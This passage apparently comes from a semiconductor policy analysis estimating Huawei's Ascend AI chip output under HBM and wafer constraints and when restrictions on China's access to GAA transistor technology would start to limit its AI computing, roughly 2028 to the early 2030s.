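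The HBM estimates are uncertain, particularly for smuggling. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers.

Wafer supply would become the next limit. The Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, and roughly 143 such dies fit on a 300 mm wafer. If 70 percent of phone chips work, random defects would leave about 35 percent of these larger dies intact, enough for 25 Ascends per wafer. Making about a million Ascend 950s a year would then take 3,500 wafers a month. If only half of the phone chips work, it would take around 9,000. Selling dies with their defective parts disabled would reduce both figures.

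SMIC looks able to make quantities like these, but not enough to match Nvidia. An Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Huawei would need around 45 million of them to equal the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output. At 25 per wafer, that would take 150,000 wafers a month. For comparison, 魏 reports that TSMC's whole 2 nm family, including A16, should reach 200,000 wafers a month in 2028.

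Chinese chips compare much better on tasks that depend mainly on memory speed, such as generating text one word at a time. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers the same memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, but less than a third as much computation. GAA helps little with these tasks because the chip's logic spends much of its time waiting for data.

### When a block on GAA would begin to matter

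Until about 2028, keeping China from making GAA chips should have little effect on its AI computing. Nvidia itself will still be selling mostly FinFET chips, and Huawei will be short of HBM whatever transistor it uses.

Huawei's lack of GAA should begin to matter from 2028. Nvidia plans to adopt GAA, backside power and stacked logic together in Feynman, while Huawei's Ascend chips stay on FinFETs with a single layer of logic. Chinese HBM production should also have grown enough by then that each chip's performance limits Huawei's total computing output.

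Lacking GAA would start to hold China back then, but a control can only prevent production that China would otherwise have achieved. Even at the pace Samsung managed with unrestricted access to tools, China would begin volume production in about 2031. The evidence therefore supports a range of roughly 2028 to the early 2030s for when controls would start to matter, and any real loss of Chinese AI chips would more likely begin toward the end of that range.

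Slower growth in Chinese HBM would push the range later, because memory would remain the tighter limit. The range would move earlier if a Chinese fab got GAA working at today's wide spacing before 2030. Huawei could then use GAA in the first folded Ascend, where lower power per transistor would especially help because the two layers share one cooling surface.
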